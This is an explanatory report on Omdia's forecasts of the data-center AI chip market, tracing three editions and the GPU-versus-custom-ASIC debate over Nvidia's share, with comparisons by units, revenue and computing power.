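# Omdia's forecasts of the data-center AI chip market: GPUs and custom ASICs

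## What Omdia forecasts, and what three editions said

Omdia is a technology research and advisory firm. It sells estimates and forecasts of how many phones, televisions, servers and chips manufacturers ship and what buyers pay for them. According to its press notices, Omdia belongs to TechTarget, Inc., a Nasdaq-listed company that does business as Informa TechTarget.

Omdia's *AI Processors for Cloud and the Data Center Forecast* covers the chips that run AI models in data centers. New editions came out in August 2024, August 2025 and August 2026. Outside Omdia's client list, people mostly know the forecast for its dollar figures for the whole market and its coverage of the competition between GPUs and custom chips. GPUs are the programmable AI chips that Nvidia dominates, and the custom chips are those that Google, Amazon and other large cloud companies have built for themselves. Both people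 who expect Nvidia to lose ground and people who expect it to keep its position quote the forecast.

Alexander Harrowell, Omdia's principal analyst for advanced computing, is the forecast's public spokesman. He began as a journalist at a mobile-industry magazine and covered 5G before AI chips. Omdia's product page for the 2022 edition also names Neil Dunay, a forecaster who works with statistical links between technological, economic, demographic and sales trends. That edition covers 2021 to 2027 and gives both the number of chips and revenue. Only subscribers can open it, so the public sees just a press release, a chart or a few sentences in the trade press.

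Omdia also sells a second set of numbers that are easy to confuse with Harrowell's. Another analyst, Manoj Sukumaran, runs the *Server Silicon Tracker* and its long-range companion, which cover the GPUs, CPUs and custom chips in data-center servers. A figure attributed only to Omdia could come from either team.

Omdia presents all of this as opinion. The disclaimer in *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot* (Galabov, 2026), a slide deck by one of its research directors, describes the firm's materials as research and viewpoints that "are not representations of fact". It adds that Omdia has no duty to update them, so an old forecast can keep circulating after the firm's view has changed.

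### What the forecast counts

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted to run the calculations of AI models quickly. Most of those calculations are multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers, and an accelerator can do thousands of them at once. Accelerators are used for training, which sets a model's internal numbers, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests.

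A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI well. Nvidia and AMD sell most of the GPUs in AI data centers. Because GPUs are programmable, buyers can use them for nearly any AI model.

A custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is less flexible than a GPU, because one company commissions it for its own data centers and kinds of work. The best-known example is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). The companies that can afford to commission one are mainly the hyperscalers, the few firms that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Omdia's term for these chips is "AI-ASIC".

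An ASSP (application-specific standard product) is also a specialized chip, but its maker offers it to any buyer. Omdia classes Huawei's Ascend series and the chips of the American companies Groq and Cerebras as ASSPs.

The August 2025 edition counts GPUs, AI ASICs, ASSPs, FPGAs for AI work, and CPUs with built-in AI hardware. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, and CPUs are the general-purpose processors found in every server. Omdia breaks the totals down by region, industry, application, memory, computing performance and power consumption.

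These category boundaries affect how to read the results. If AMD takes an order away from Nvidia, Nvidia's share falls but the GPU share does not change. A Chinese cloud company that buys Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's lowers the GPU share without raising the custom ASIC share. The boundary between ASIC and ASSP is also getting harder to draw, because Google has begun to offer its TPUs to outside customers.

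### August 2024: a market that doubles and slows

In the first of the three editions, Omdia estimated that the market had grown from just under $10 billion in 2022 to $78 billion in 2024, and expected it to reach $151 billion in 2029. EP&T Magazine's *AI data centre chip demand to reach $151B in 2029* (2024) reported the figures and Harrowell's reasoning. By these figures, the market nearly tripled each year from 2022 to 2024 and would then grow by about 14% a year.

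Omdia forecast a "distinct inflection point" in 2026, when the driver of growth would shift from adoption of the technology to changes in demand for AI applications. The idea is familiar in hardware markets, where a first wave of buyers equips itself from scratch and later sales depend on how much people use what they bought.

Harrowell based the case for a slowdown on changes in the size and efficiency of AI models. Harrowell argued that the biggest models had not grown since January 2021 and that developers had turned to a much greater variety of smaller ones. Models of a given size were also becoming more efficient with each generation. Both trends reduce the hardware needed for a given task, and Harrowell called them a headwind for investment.

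Harrowell acknowledged that the same trends have a second effect. Cheaper models let more organizations take part, which "tends to make up in breadth what is lost in depth". Inference would also become much more important as more users and applications required more machines. His premises don't determine which effect is larger, so the 14% a year is Omdia's judgment of the balance. A reader who expected breadth to outweigh depth by more could accept every premise and still forecast a much bigger market.

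The edition covered custom chips only briefly. Harrowell saw hyperscalers' designs, "especially Google's TPUs, starting to capture market share from GPUs", and expected them to become increasingly important. Omdia published no figure for how much share they had taken.

### August 2025: a higher level and a flatter slope

A year later, Omdia put the 2024 market at $123 billion, 58% more than the $78 billion it had estimated during 2024. It forecast $207 billion for 2025, which was more than its earlier forecast for 2029, and $286 billion for 2030.

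Omdia attributed the revision to the boom in AI infrastructure. Most of the difference seems to come from chip sales that Omdia had not forecast, rather than from a broader definition of the market. The 2025 release mentions CPUs with AI hardware and the product page for the 2022 edition does not, but a broader count would probably have raised the figure for 2022 as well. The release gives growth of over 250% a year between 2022 and 2024. Working back at that rate from $123 billion in 2024 gives about $10 billion for 2022, the same as in the previous edition.

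Omdia projected growth of around 67% from 2024 to 2025, but an average of under 7% a year between 2025, when it put the market at $207 billion, and 2030, when it expected $286 billion. The later rate is about half what the 2024 edition had assumed for its own later years. Omdia had raised its estimate of the market's size while becoming more cautious about its later growth. Other forecasters did not share this caution. TechInsights' *Narrative*, from a rival research firm, gives a similar figure for 2025, $220 billion, but more than $800 billion for 2030.

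In this edition, 2026 is again a turning point, this time for AI infrastructure's share of data-center spending, which Omdia expected to peak that year and then taper toward 2030. Essentially every additional dollar spent on data centers in 2026 would be due to AI. Omdia still expected the AI chip market to grow through 2030, and "peaking" in the release's headline refers to growth rather than sales.

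The reasons given for demand had also changed. Harrowell now listed three: companies were adopting AI applications, many more organizations could fine-tune models (train existing ones further for a particular purpose), and reasoning models had arrived. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In doing so, they produce large numbers of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, that never appear in the final output. These tokens still take computing time, so a single question can take many times as much computing time as before.

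Harrowell weighed this against the same two headwinds as the year before, the shift to smaller, specialized models and the gains in efficiency. He gave more detail about the efficiency gains, which came from better selection of training data, advances in basic model design, and improvements in how operators run inference. The new element was reasoning models. In 2024 Omdia had expected inference to grow with the number of users, and by 2025 the computing needed for each question was growing too.

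Omdia still called Nvidia the dominant vendor and reported that alternatives to GPUs were gaining traction, including custom ASICs, such as the TPU, and ASSPs from Huawei, Groq and Cerebras. It also credited AMD with significant progress after heavy investment in software in 2024, though AMD's Instinct chips are GPUs that compete with Nvidia's. Omdia wrote in the headline that custom ASICs were gaining ground, but its release included no figure for that gain in chips or dollars.

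### August 2026: custom chips ahead in units, GPUs ahead in revenue

In the third edition, the first to give a number, Omdia forecasts that 10.5 million custom ASICs will ship in 2028, against 10.1 million GPUs. It still expects GPU revenue to stay ahead to 2032, with the gap beginning to narrow in 2029.

No release from Omdia has surfaced for this edition, and the public account of it comes from the Chinese press. The fullest version is *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026), published on August 21 by the technology site ITHome (IT之家). A week later, two financial outlets, Securities Times (证券时报) and Yicai (第一财经), ran short items within four minutes of each other, both titled *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU* (2026). Their wording is nearly identical, so both probably drew on one text, and they add little independent confirmation. But the unit figures match in all three reports, and there is no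 particular reason to doubt them.

Omdia attributes the split result to price. GPUs are very expensive and getting more so, which for now outweighs the faster growth in shipments of custom chips. If the revenue gap starts to narrow only in 2029, it will do so a year after custom ASICs pass GPUs in number, in 2028.

Harrowell's public reasoning in this edition concerns a short list of very large construction programs, whereas in the two earlier editions most of it concerned models and how people use them. According to IT之家, Google's seventh-generation TPU is already producing strong growth for its cloud business, and Google has opened the chip to outside customers for the first time. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba are all due to launch major chips or increase production of them in 2027 and 2028. Omdia counts at least three more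 projects whose owners have not identified themselves, and suggests that one may belong to the Japanese investment group SoftBank and another to Anthropic. The planned capacity of each program is at least a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

Broadcom, the American chip company that helps many of these customers design their chips, has confirmed that Google, OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance are among its clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). OpenAI's agreement covers 10 gigawatts, with the first deployment planned for the second half of 2026. SoftBank's project is less certain, because analysts have named SoftBank, together with the chip designer Arm, only as a possible future customer.

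Omdia also points to the growing number of suppliers. Google's eighth-generation TPU comes in two versions, the v8t for training and the v8i for inference, and the Taiwanese firm MediaTek has won work on the v8i. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) says Google wants to avoid the 15% to 20% markup that Broadcom charges for handling the whole job. MediaTek's managers expect $2 billion from the v8i in the last quarter of 2026 and several billion in 2027.

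Qualcomm is building an ASIC for ByteDance and expects $5 billion in data-center revenue in 2027. Custom work should bring in $2 billion of that, half from ByteDance and half from a hyperscaler Qualcomm has not named. The rest should come from its own AI200 and AI250 products. IT之家 also mentions Samsung's work for Tesla, but those chips go into cars, so they don't count as data-center processors.

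Omdia's forecast depends on about ten programs and is sensitive to each of them. It has custom ASICs leading GPUs in 2028 by 400,000 chips out of 20.6 million, or 51% to 49%. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts. A gigawatt then powers half a million chips, so delaying one gigawatt of custom hardware from 2028 to 2029 would put GPUs ahead in 2028. The steep rise in custom chips is therefore much more reliable than the exact year in which they overtake GPUs.

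### What "to 2032" means, and what Omdia has not published

The Chinese wording in 证券时报 allows two readings of the statement that GPU revenue leads "to 2032". Omdia may expect custom ASICs to overtake GPUs in revenue that year, or 2032 may be the last year in the forecast, with GPUs still ahead.

Earlier editions support the second reading, because each ran to a fixed end year and Omdia tended to quote that year in public. The 2022 edition stopped at 2027. The chart from the 2024 edition in Evertiq's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029* is labeled 2022–29, and the last public figure from the 2025 edition is for 2030. The pattern is not a perfect fit, since all three end five years after the edition year, which would put the end of the 2026 edition at 2031, not 2032. Still, a crossing in revenue would be bigger news than a crossing in units, and none of the reports announces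 one. The end of the forecast period is the likelier meaning, and the reports do not support citing Omdia as predicting that custom ASICs will earn more than GPUs in 2032.

The table shows how little of the split between GPUs and custom ASICs is public.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole market | 2022, 2024 and 2029 | 2024, 2025 and 2030 | Not public |
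| Unit shipments, GPUs and custom ASICs | Not public | Not public | 2028 only |
| Revenue, GPUs and custom ASICs | Not public | Not public | No amounts; GPUs ahead to 2032, gap narrowing from 2029 |
| Average selling prices | Not public | Not public | No amounts; GPU prices high and rising |

No edition has a public figure for the revenue share of GPUs or custom ASICs in any year. The size of the gap that narrows from 2029 is not public either, so readers without a subscription cannot tell whether custom chips end the period close behind GPUs or far behind. Subscribers presumably can, since the product includes revenue as well as volume.

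Omdia's latest public forecast for the whole market in 2030 is still the $286 billion it published in August 2025, which is probably out of date. In August 2026 the firm raised its forecast for 2026 growth in worldwide semiconductor revenue to 94.1%, a figure 证券时报 also reported, and said the reason was that AI demand exceeded supply. Much of that growth is in memory chips, so it can't be used directly to calculate a new total for AI processors.

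## Two readings of the forecasts in the argument over Nvidia's share

One side of the argument over Nvidia's share can cite the number of chips in Omdia's August 2026 forecast, and the other can cite the revenue. Most people on both sides also base their arguments on what the chips cost, how hard it is to switch, and who the buyers are.

### The case that custom chips will erode Nvidia's share

Nvidia charges about $30,000 for a high-end accelerator, and its profit margin of 75% is roughly 20 points wider than its nearest rivals', according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In*, a Bloomberg News article from August 2026. A customer that commissions its own chip avoids paying much of that margin. Designing the chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a hyperscaler can spread that cost over many chips. A $500 million design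 adds only $500 per chip if the company makes a million. The chip can therefore be slower than Nvidia's and still do the same work for less money.

Nvidia's biggest customers are also the companies best able to switch to chips of their own. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates who owns AI chips. If those customers moved half of their orders to their own chips, Nvidia would lose about a quarter of its data-center revenue.

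Google has gone furthest, training Gemini 3, a leading model when it came out in November 2025, entirely on TPUs. The Economist's *Google challenges Nvidia dominance as AI chips shift*, published that month, estimated that a TPU costs between a tenth and a half as much as an equivalent Nvidia chip. That range is too wide to show how much a given buyer would save, but even the smallest saving would be half the cost of the chip. The investment-research firm Bernstein estimates that GPUs make up more than two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI server rack.

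Google's decision to sell TPUs to outsiders makes the threat bigger, because the chips can now replace GPUs that other companies would have bought, not just those Google would have bought itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in October 2025 that it planned to use up to a million TPUs. A month later, Nvidia's market value fell by more than $100 billion on reports that Meta was also in talks to use them. Hendi Susanto, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Gabelli, told Bloomberg that the move by Google and Amazon into selling chips to others "came on us relatively fast".

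Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that the company's chip operation would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion as a separate business, and that its sales were growing by more than 100% a year. OpenAI plans to put its first chip, Jalapeño, into data centers in late 2026. Richard Ho, who runs its chip program, called it a step toward "real full control over the entire infrastructure stack" and said OpenAI might let other businesses use its chips. Omdia's list of programs at Microsoft, Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba suggests that many more such chips are coming.

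These chips can compete more easily in inference than in training. Researchers who train models need flexible hardware because they keep trying new methods, whereas a company that runs one finished model for millions of users can tailor a chip to that model. Sid Sheth, chief executive of the startup d-Matrix, told Bloomberg that "brute-forcing inference with a single chip is not going to work". But startups such as d-Matrix and Cerebras sell to any buyer, so in Omdia's terms their chips are ASSPs rather than custom ASICs.

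Many of the people who make this case, including Jassy and Sheth, have chips to sell, but some independent analysts agree with them. In *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance*, Joseph Chen (2026) reported that an analyst at DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, thought the change could come as early as 2027.

### The case that Nvidia keeps most of the money

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, argued the opposite. He called Google "a very special case", because it had started designing chips long before the current boom, and dismissed other companies' efforts as "super adorable and simple". Huang has since stepped down, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) names Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, as interim chief executive.

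Software is a large part of this case. Nvidia built CUDA, the platform programmers use to run software on its GPUs, for a wide range of applications, and AI developers know it well. Google wrote its TPU software with its own products in mind, so an outside customer has to adapt its programs and retrain its staff. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners also doubts how many TPUs Google will want to sell, since it can earn more by steering customers to its cloud service.

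Nvidia's pace makes it harder to catch. It now overhauls its designs every year, while a competitor can take years to develop a new chip, which often doesn't work properly at the first attempt. By the time a custom chip is ready, it has to compete with a newer GPU than the one its designers set out to beat. OpenAI's first chip will handle only inference, and OpenAI will keep training its models on Nvidia's GPUs. Broadcom, its design partner, plans the next version for 2028.

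Nvidia has also reserved much of the supply. Most AI chip companies depend on Taiwan's TSMC for manufacturing, and Kunjan Sobhani of Bloomberg Intelligence argues that Nvidia's purchasing power makes it harder for smaller rivals to get enough capacity. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. Custom chip designers may look for other manufacturers, and IT之家 mentions an industry rumor that one large program will use Intel.

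So far, buyers have accepted higher prices. Bloomberg reported in August that some of Nvidia's biggest customers had learned that its AI servers would cost over 15% more in many cases. About a quarter of Amazon's capital spending still goes to Nvidia. Meta, whose interest in TPUs had alarmed investors, was spending more on Nvidia's products by the summer of 2026.

The most recent results are the best evidence for this side. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, gives the split by type of customer. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz gives the same amounts in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026), citing the finance chief's commentary. The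 table adds the amounts for a year earlier, calculated from the growth rates.

| Nvidia's data-center customers | Quarter to October 2026 | A year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | about $35 billion | 71% |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers | $47.5 billion | about $16 billion | 195% |
| Total | $107.6 billion | about $51 billion | 110% |

Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 44% of the revenue, up from about 31% a year earlier, and for more than half of the revenue growth. Many of them are "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI computing. Tunguz argues that these buyers protect Nvidia because they "build no competing chips". The hyperscalers do build competing chips, but their spending on Nvidia's products still rose by 71%.

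Tunguz's claim needs two qualifications. He counts AI labs among the buyers without chips of their own, but OpenAI has one and Anthropic is planning one. Neoclouds rent capacity to labs like these, so part of the $47.5 billion depends on companies that may later need fewer GPUs. Nvidia also helps finance this group. It has committed $102 billion to leasing cloud and data-center capacity, $32 billion of it directly with neoclouds, and Kress has said the company will be "disciplined & selective" in its support. The group's share of revenue fell by about a point from the previous quarter, too little to call a trend.

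Nvidia's data-center revenue also covers more than GPUs. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, describes a shift toward complete racks that combine processors, memory and networking. Nvidia can also earn money from companies that replace its GPUs with custom chips, because it licenses technology that connects those chips to its own systems. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* lists an expanded partnership of this kind with MediaTek, which also works on Google's TPU.

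The results also include a less favorable forecast, in which Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% next quarter. Competition could be a cause, but so could memory prices and the cost of building whole racks. The margin would still be very high.

### What people have concluded from Omdia's figures

Omdia's estimates entered this argument in December 2024, when the Financial Times published the firm's figures for purchases of Hopper chips, Nvidia's main AI product that year. Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 and Meta 224,000, while ByteDance and the Chinese internet company Tencent had ordered about 230,000 each. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* also lists about 200,000 for Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google.

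The newspaper concluded that Microsoft's stock of chips gave it an advantage in building the next AI systems, according to the text reproduced in Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*. In *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*, the German technology site heise put Microsoft's purchases at almost $15 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip. It cautioned that some of the chips might be for OpenAI, then Microsoft's close partner. PC Gamer expressed surprise in *Microsoft is Nvidia's biggest AI chip buyer of the year* that two of the largest buyers were Chinese.

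Either side can cite this count. Google bought the fewest Hoppers of the companies listed and had the most advanced custom chip, which fits the first position. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together bought almost 1.1 million Hoppers in a year when all four had custom chip programs, which fits the second. One year's purchases can't show whether custom chips were replacing GPUs or adding to them.

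Wccftech's *Google Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) Are Eating NVIDIA's Lunch* used Omdia's research to argue that Nvidia was already losing business to Google. The article also cited the opposing view of the bank Citi, which expected GPUs and custom chips to coexist and GPUs to keep 75% of a $380 billion market in 2028.

In August 2025, news outlets picked up the phrase "custom ASICs gain ground" from the headline of Omdia's release. Some made the claim stronger, although the release did not quantify the gain. TechIntelPro wrote in *Omdia* (2025) that custom ASICs "challenge NVIDIA's GPU dominance" and described the market as peaking in 2026, although Omdia expected sales to keep growing to 2030. Juan Pedro Tomás of RCR Wireless was more careful in *AIDC chip market to hit $286 billion by 2030*. He summarized the point as competition expanding beyond Nvidia and included Omdia's statement that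 Nvidia continued to dominate.

In August 2026, IT之家, Securities Times and Yicai all ran headlines about custom ASICs passing GPUs in shipments. All three gave the revenue forecast only in the body of the article, and none concluded that Nvidia would earn less. Someone who read only the headlines would come away with the first position, though the full articles contain support for the second.

Several well-known articles make the same argument without Omdia's data. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts that custom chips will pass GPUs in 2028. The claim that Google alone could match Nvidia in number of chips comes from the brokerage Fubon (TechSpot, *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*, 2026). These separate estimates differ by millions of chips, so they don't confirm Omdia's figures, even where they agree on the direction.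 In *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, Shilov (2026) covered the same claim about Google and called it "not necessarily a problem for Nvidia".

### Losing share without losing revenue

A company's revenue is its market share multiplied by the size of the market. If the market grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks, revenue rises.

Suppose GPUs' share of all spending on AI chips falls from 80% in 2025 to 50% in 2030, figures invented for this example. In Omdia's 2025 forecast, the market grows from $207 billion to $286 billion over that period, so GPU revenue would fall from $166 billion to $143 billion. TechInsights expected the market to grow from $220 billion to more than $800 billion, so GPU revenue would rise from $176 billion to more than $400 billion. The share shrinks by a factor of 1.6 in both cases, but the market grows by a factor of about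 1.4 in Omdia's forecast and more than 3.6 in TechInsights'.

Much of what the two sides say is therefore compatible, since custom chips could win half of the market while Nvidia's sales doubled. The two sides disagree mainly about how to measure the split and how large the market will be. Custom chips look much stronger when the split is measured in chips rather than dollars. The size of the market determines whether a smaller share would leave Nvidia with less money or more.

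## Chips, dollars or computing power: how the split is measured

Omdia's August 2026 forecast of 10.5 million custom ASICs and 10.1 million GPUs gives custom ASICs 51% of the chips in 2028. How the money divides depends on how much more a GPU costs. Call that ratio k, so that k = 2 means a GPU costs twice as much as a custom ASIC. The GPUs' share of spending on the two groups is then:

10.1k / (10.1k + 10.5)

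If GPUs and custom ASICs sell for the same average price (k = 1), GPUs account for 49% of revenue. Their share rises to 66% if they cost twice as much as ASICs (k = 2) and 79% if they cost four times as much (k = 4). GPUs lead in revenue once their average price is more than about 4% higher (k ≈ 1.04). These values of k are illustrative because Omdia has not published its average selling prices.

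### What the chips cost

Epoch AI has published price estimates for most of the main chips. For Nvidia's chips, it uses press reports, analysts' estimates and the company's statements. For Google's TPUs, it adds Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of silicon, memory and packaging. Epoch AI also gives each chip's speed compared with the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

| Chip | Type | Estimated price | Speed (H100 = 1) |
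|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | GPU | $43,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B200 | GPU | $37,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia H20, a weakened version for China | GPU | $12,000 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v7 | Custom ASIC | $12,000 | 2.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | Custom ASIC | $4,100 | 0.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Custom ASIC | $4,000 | 0.7 |

In Epoch AI's sales data for the first three quarters of 2025, the average GPU from Nvidia or AMD cost about $30,400 and the average chip from Google or Amazon about $4,200. That makes k about 7, which would give GPUs 87% of spending in 2028. But custom chips are becoming more expensive. A B300 costs only 3.6 times as much as a TPU v7, and at that ratio GPUs' share would be 78%.

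An older forecast from the research firm Gartner implies a similar ratio. Priestley (2024), in *Forecast Analysis*, expected custom ASICs to make up more than half of data-center accelerators by 2028. Custom chips for inference would bring in $4.2 billion that year, about 13% of the $32.8 billion value of all AI accelerators in servers. The market has since outgrown these amounts, but a 13% share of the money for half of the chips again gives a k of about 7. The true ratio would be lower if some of the custom chips were for training, since the $4.2 billion excludes those.

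Omdia's expectation that GPUs will stay ahead in revenue depends on their prices staying high, and forecasters disagree about whether they will. In November the chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of accelerator spending for 2028 to 2030 by 28% to 41%. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes the cut mainly to lower prices rather than fewer chips, and reports that most of the reduction fell on Nvidia. If GPU prices halved while custom chips cost the same, k would fall from 7 to 3.5 and the GPUs' share of spending would fall from 87% to 77%, even if no buyers switched.

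### What each measure leaves out

Custom chips look small when measured by revenue, partly because their owners don't charge themselves a profit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Nvidia's price includes its 75% gross margin. The figure for Google's chips includes Broadcom's margin, which Epoch AI estimates at about 60%, but no profit for Google.

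A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and a TPU v7 about $5,000, so the Nvidia chip costs roughly 1.3 times as much to produce but three times as much to buy. If Omdia's 2028 chips were valued at production cost, using the same 1.3 ratio, GPUs would make up 56% of the total. Revenue is the right measure of what Nvidia earns, but it exaggerates how much more hardware GPU buyers get.

At $4,000 each, the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had in place by February 2026 cost $5.6 billion. Jassy put the chip operation at more than $25 billion a year as a separate business, according to Advisor Perspectives. The two amounts cover different periods and products, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a forecaster who valued Amazon's chips as Jassy does would report a much higher revenue share for custom ASICs than one who used their cost to Amazon.

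Google's sales to outsiders will have a similar effect. Once other companies buy TPUs directly, Epoch AI plans to use the average price that all customers pay. The revenue share of custom chips could then rise even if Google's TPU shipments didn't increase.

Networking equipment makes up 15% to 20% of Nvidia's data-center sales, and some customers buy complete servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack with 72 B200 chips costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, well above the price Epoch AI gives for the chip. Comparing Nvidia's total data-center revenue with the cost of TPU chips alone would therefore overstate the GPUs' share.

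Counting unit shipments avoids these problems but treats every chip as equal. A B200 can do about 17 times as many calculations per second as an H20, yet each counts as one Nvidia GPU. A TPU v7 and a Trainium2 also count equally, although the TPU is more than three times as fast. A company can raise its share of units by choosing many small chips over a few large ones.

It is also unclear what counts as one chip. Manufacturers cut silicon wafers into pieces called dies and often join several dies in one package, the finished component. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped six million GPUs of its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. He was counting dies, and each package holds two, so Epoch AI treats the figure as three million packages.

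Some market reports keep such counts separate. Yole Group's *Computing and AI for Data Centers 2026* (2026), for example, covers both finished devices and wafers. Omdia presumably counts packages, which are what buyers install, though the public accounts of its forecast don't give the unit. Counting two dies for each GPU but one package for each custom chip would turn the near-tie Omdia forecasts for 2028 into a lead of almost two to one for GPUs.

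Measuring the split by computing power accounts for how much each chip can do. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of those chips. These operations are a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI. By this measure, a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100s.

By this measure, the average GPU sold in the first three quarters of 2025 was 2.2 times as powerful as the average chip from Google or Amazon. The newest chips in the table are much closer, and the B300 is only about 8% ahead of the TPU v7. If GPUs and custom chips are as evenly matched in 2028, their shares of computing power will be almost the same as their shares of units. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It is based on the chips' specified peak speeds, which they rarely reach in practice.

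### When custom ASICs pass GPUs

Most forecasts of the crossover are based on unit shipments. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) is the most specific and forecasts that 15.3 million of the 26 million accelerators shipped in 2027 will be ASICs. Chen had reported in June that a crossover in 2027 was possible.

| Forecaster | Published | Custom ASICs catch or pass GPUs | Custom ASICs that year | GPUs that year |
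|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priestley (Gartner) | May 2024 | By 2028 | More than half of accelerators | Not public |
| TechInsights | Review of the fourth quarter of 2024 | By 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| Counterpoint Research | January 2026 | 2028 | Over 15 million | Fewer than custom ASICs |
| Omdia | August 2026 | 2028 | 10.5 million | 10.1 million |
| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | 2027 | 15.3 million | About 10.7 million |

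The two forecasts give similar dates but different quantities. DIGITIMES expects about as many GPUs in 2027 as Omdia does in 2028, so the firms mostly disagree about custom ASICs. Google accounts for much of the difference. DIGITIMES expects Google to ship 8 million chips in 2027, three-quarters of Omdia's 2028 forecast for all custom ASICs.

Part of the gap may come from how Huawei's chips are classified. Omdia classes them as ASSPs, whereas DIGITIMES divides the market into ASICs and GPUs and probably puts any Huawei chips it counts among the ASICs. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped only about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and even triple that number would explain only about half of the difference. DIGITIMES also counts only high-end chips, which should make its total smaller than Omdia's. It warns that shortages of memory, circuit boards and chip-packaging materials may hold back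 shipments, so its forecast could still prove too high.

Counterpoint Research's figure for 2028 is also more than 40% above Omdia's. One possible reason is that Counterpoint checks its numbers against chip factories' wafer use and planned capacity. Factories process wafers months before the finished chips reach a data center. If shipments were growing by 50% a year, counting chips six months earlier would raise the year's total by about 22%.

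Judging by Counterpoint's other figures, however, Counterpoint and Omdia seem to count in much the same way. Counterpoint expects the ten largest companies to deploy more than 40 million custom chips from 2024 to 2028, with shipments tripling between 2024 and 2027. If about 15 million ship in 2028 and growth before that is steady, shipments come to about 3.3 million in 2024 and about 10 million in 2027. Amazon had 36% of the 2024 market, or about 1.2 million chips. Omdia's estimate for Amazon that year, which Epoch AI cites, was 1.3 million.

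If Counterpoint had counted dies, or small chips that Omdia ignores, its number for Amazon should have been much higher than Omdia's. The Omdia estimate may have come from the firm's server team rather than Harrowell's, and the calculation relies on rounded figures, but the more likely explanation is that Counterpoint expects faster growth. Omdia published its forecast seven months after Counterpoint, so newer information could also have made it more cautious, although DIGITIMES published even later and is the most optimistic of the three.

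The growth rates in the DIGITIMES report imply about 7.2 million ASICs and 8.5 million GPUs in 2026. By that count, ASICs make up 46% of the units and have not caught up with GPUs by the date TechInsights gave.

TechInsights probably uses a broader category, though. It put ASIC sales at $10 billion in the second quarter of 2025, while Epoch AI's data give only $4.6 billion for Google and Amazon, or $8.3 billion with Huawei. If Huawei is included and Epoch AI's later, lower estimates for Amazon are used, about 3.4 million ASICs shipped in the first three quarters of 2025, against 3.6 million GPUs. TechInsights may therefore be right by its own definition, but it has published no later unit count to check this against.

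### Nvidia's share today

Two articles from 2026 gave very different figures for Nvidia's current position. In August, the Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at roughly 90%. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) said that Nvidia supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power.

The second figure matches Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total computing power, and probably comes from it. Epoch AI published the data on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the newspaper used that version of the data, its three-fifths figure describes the market at the end of 2025.

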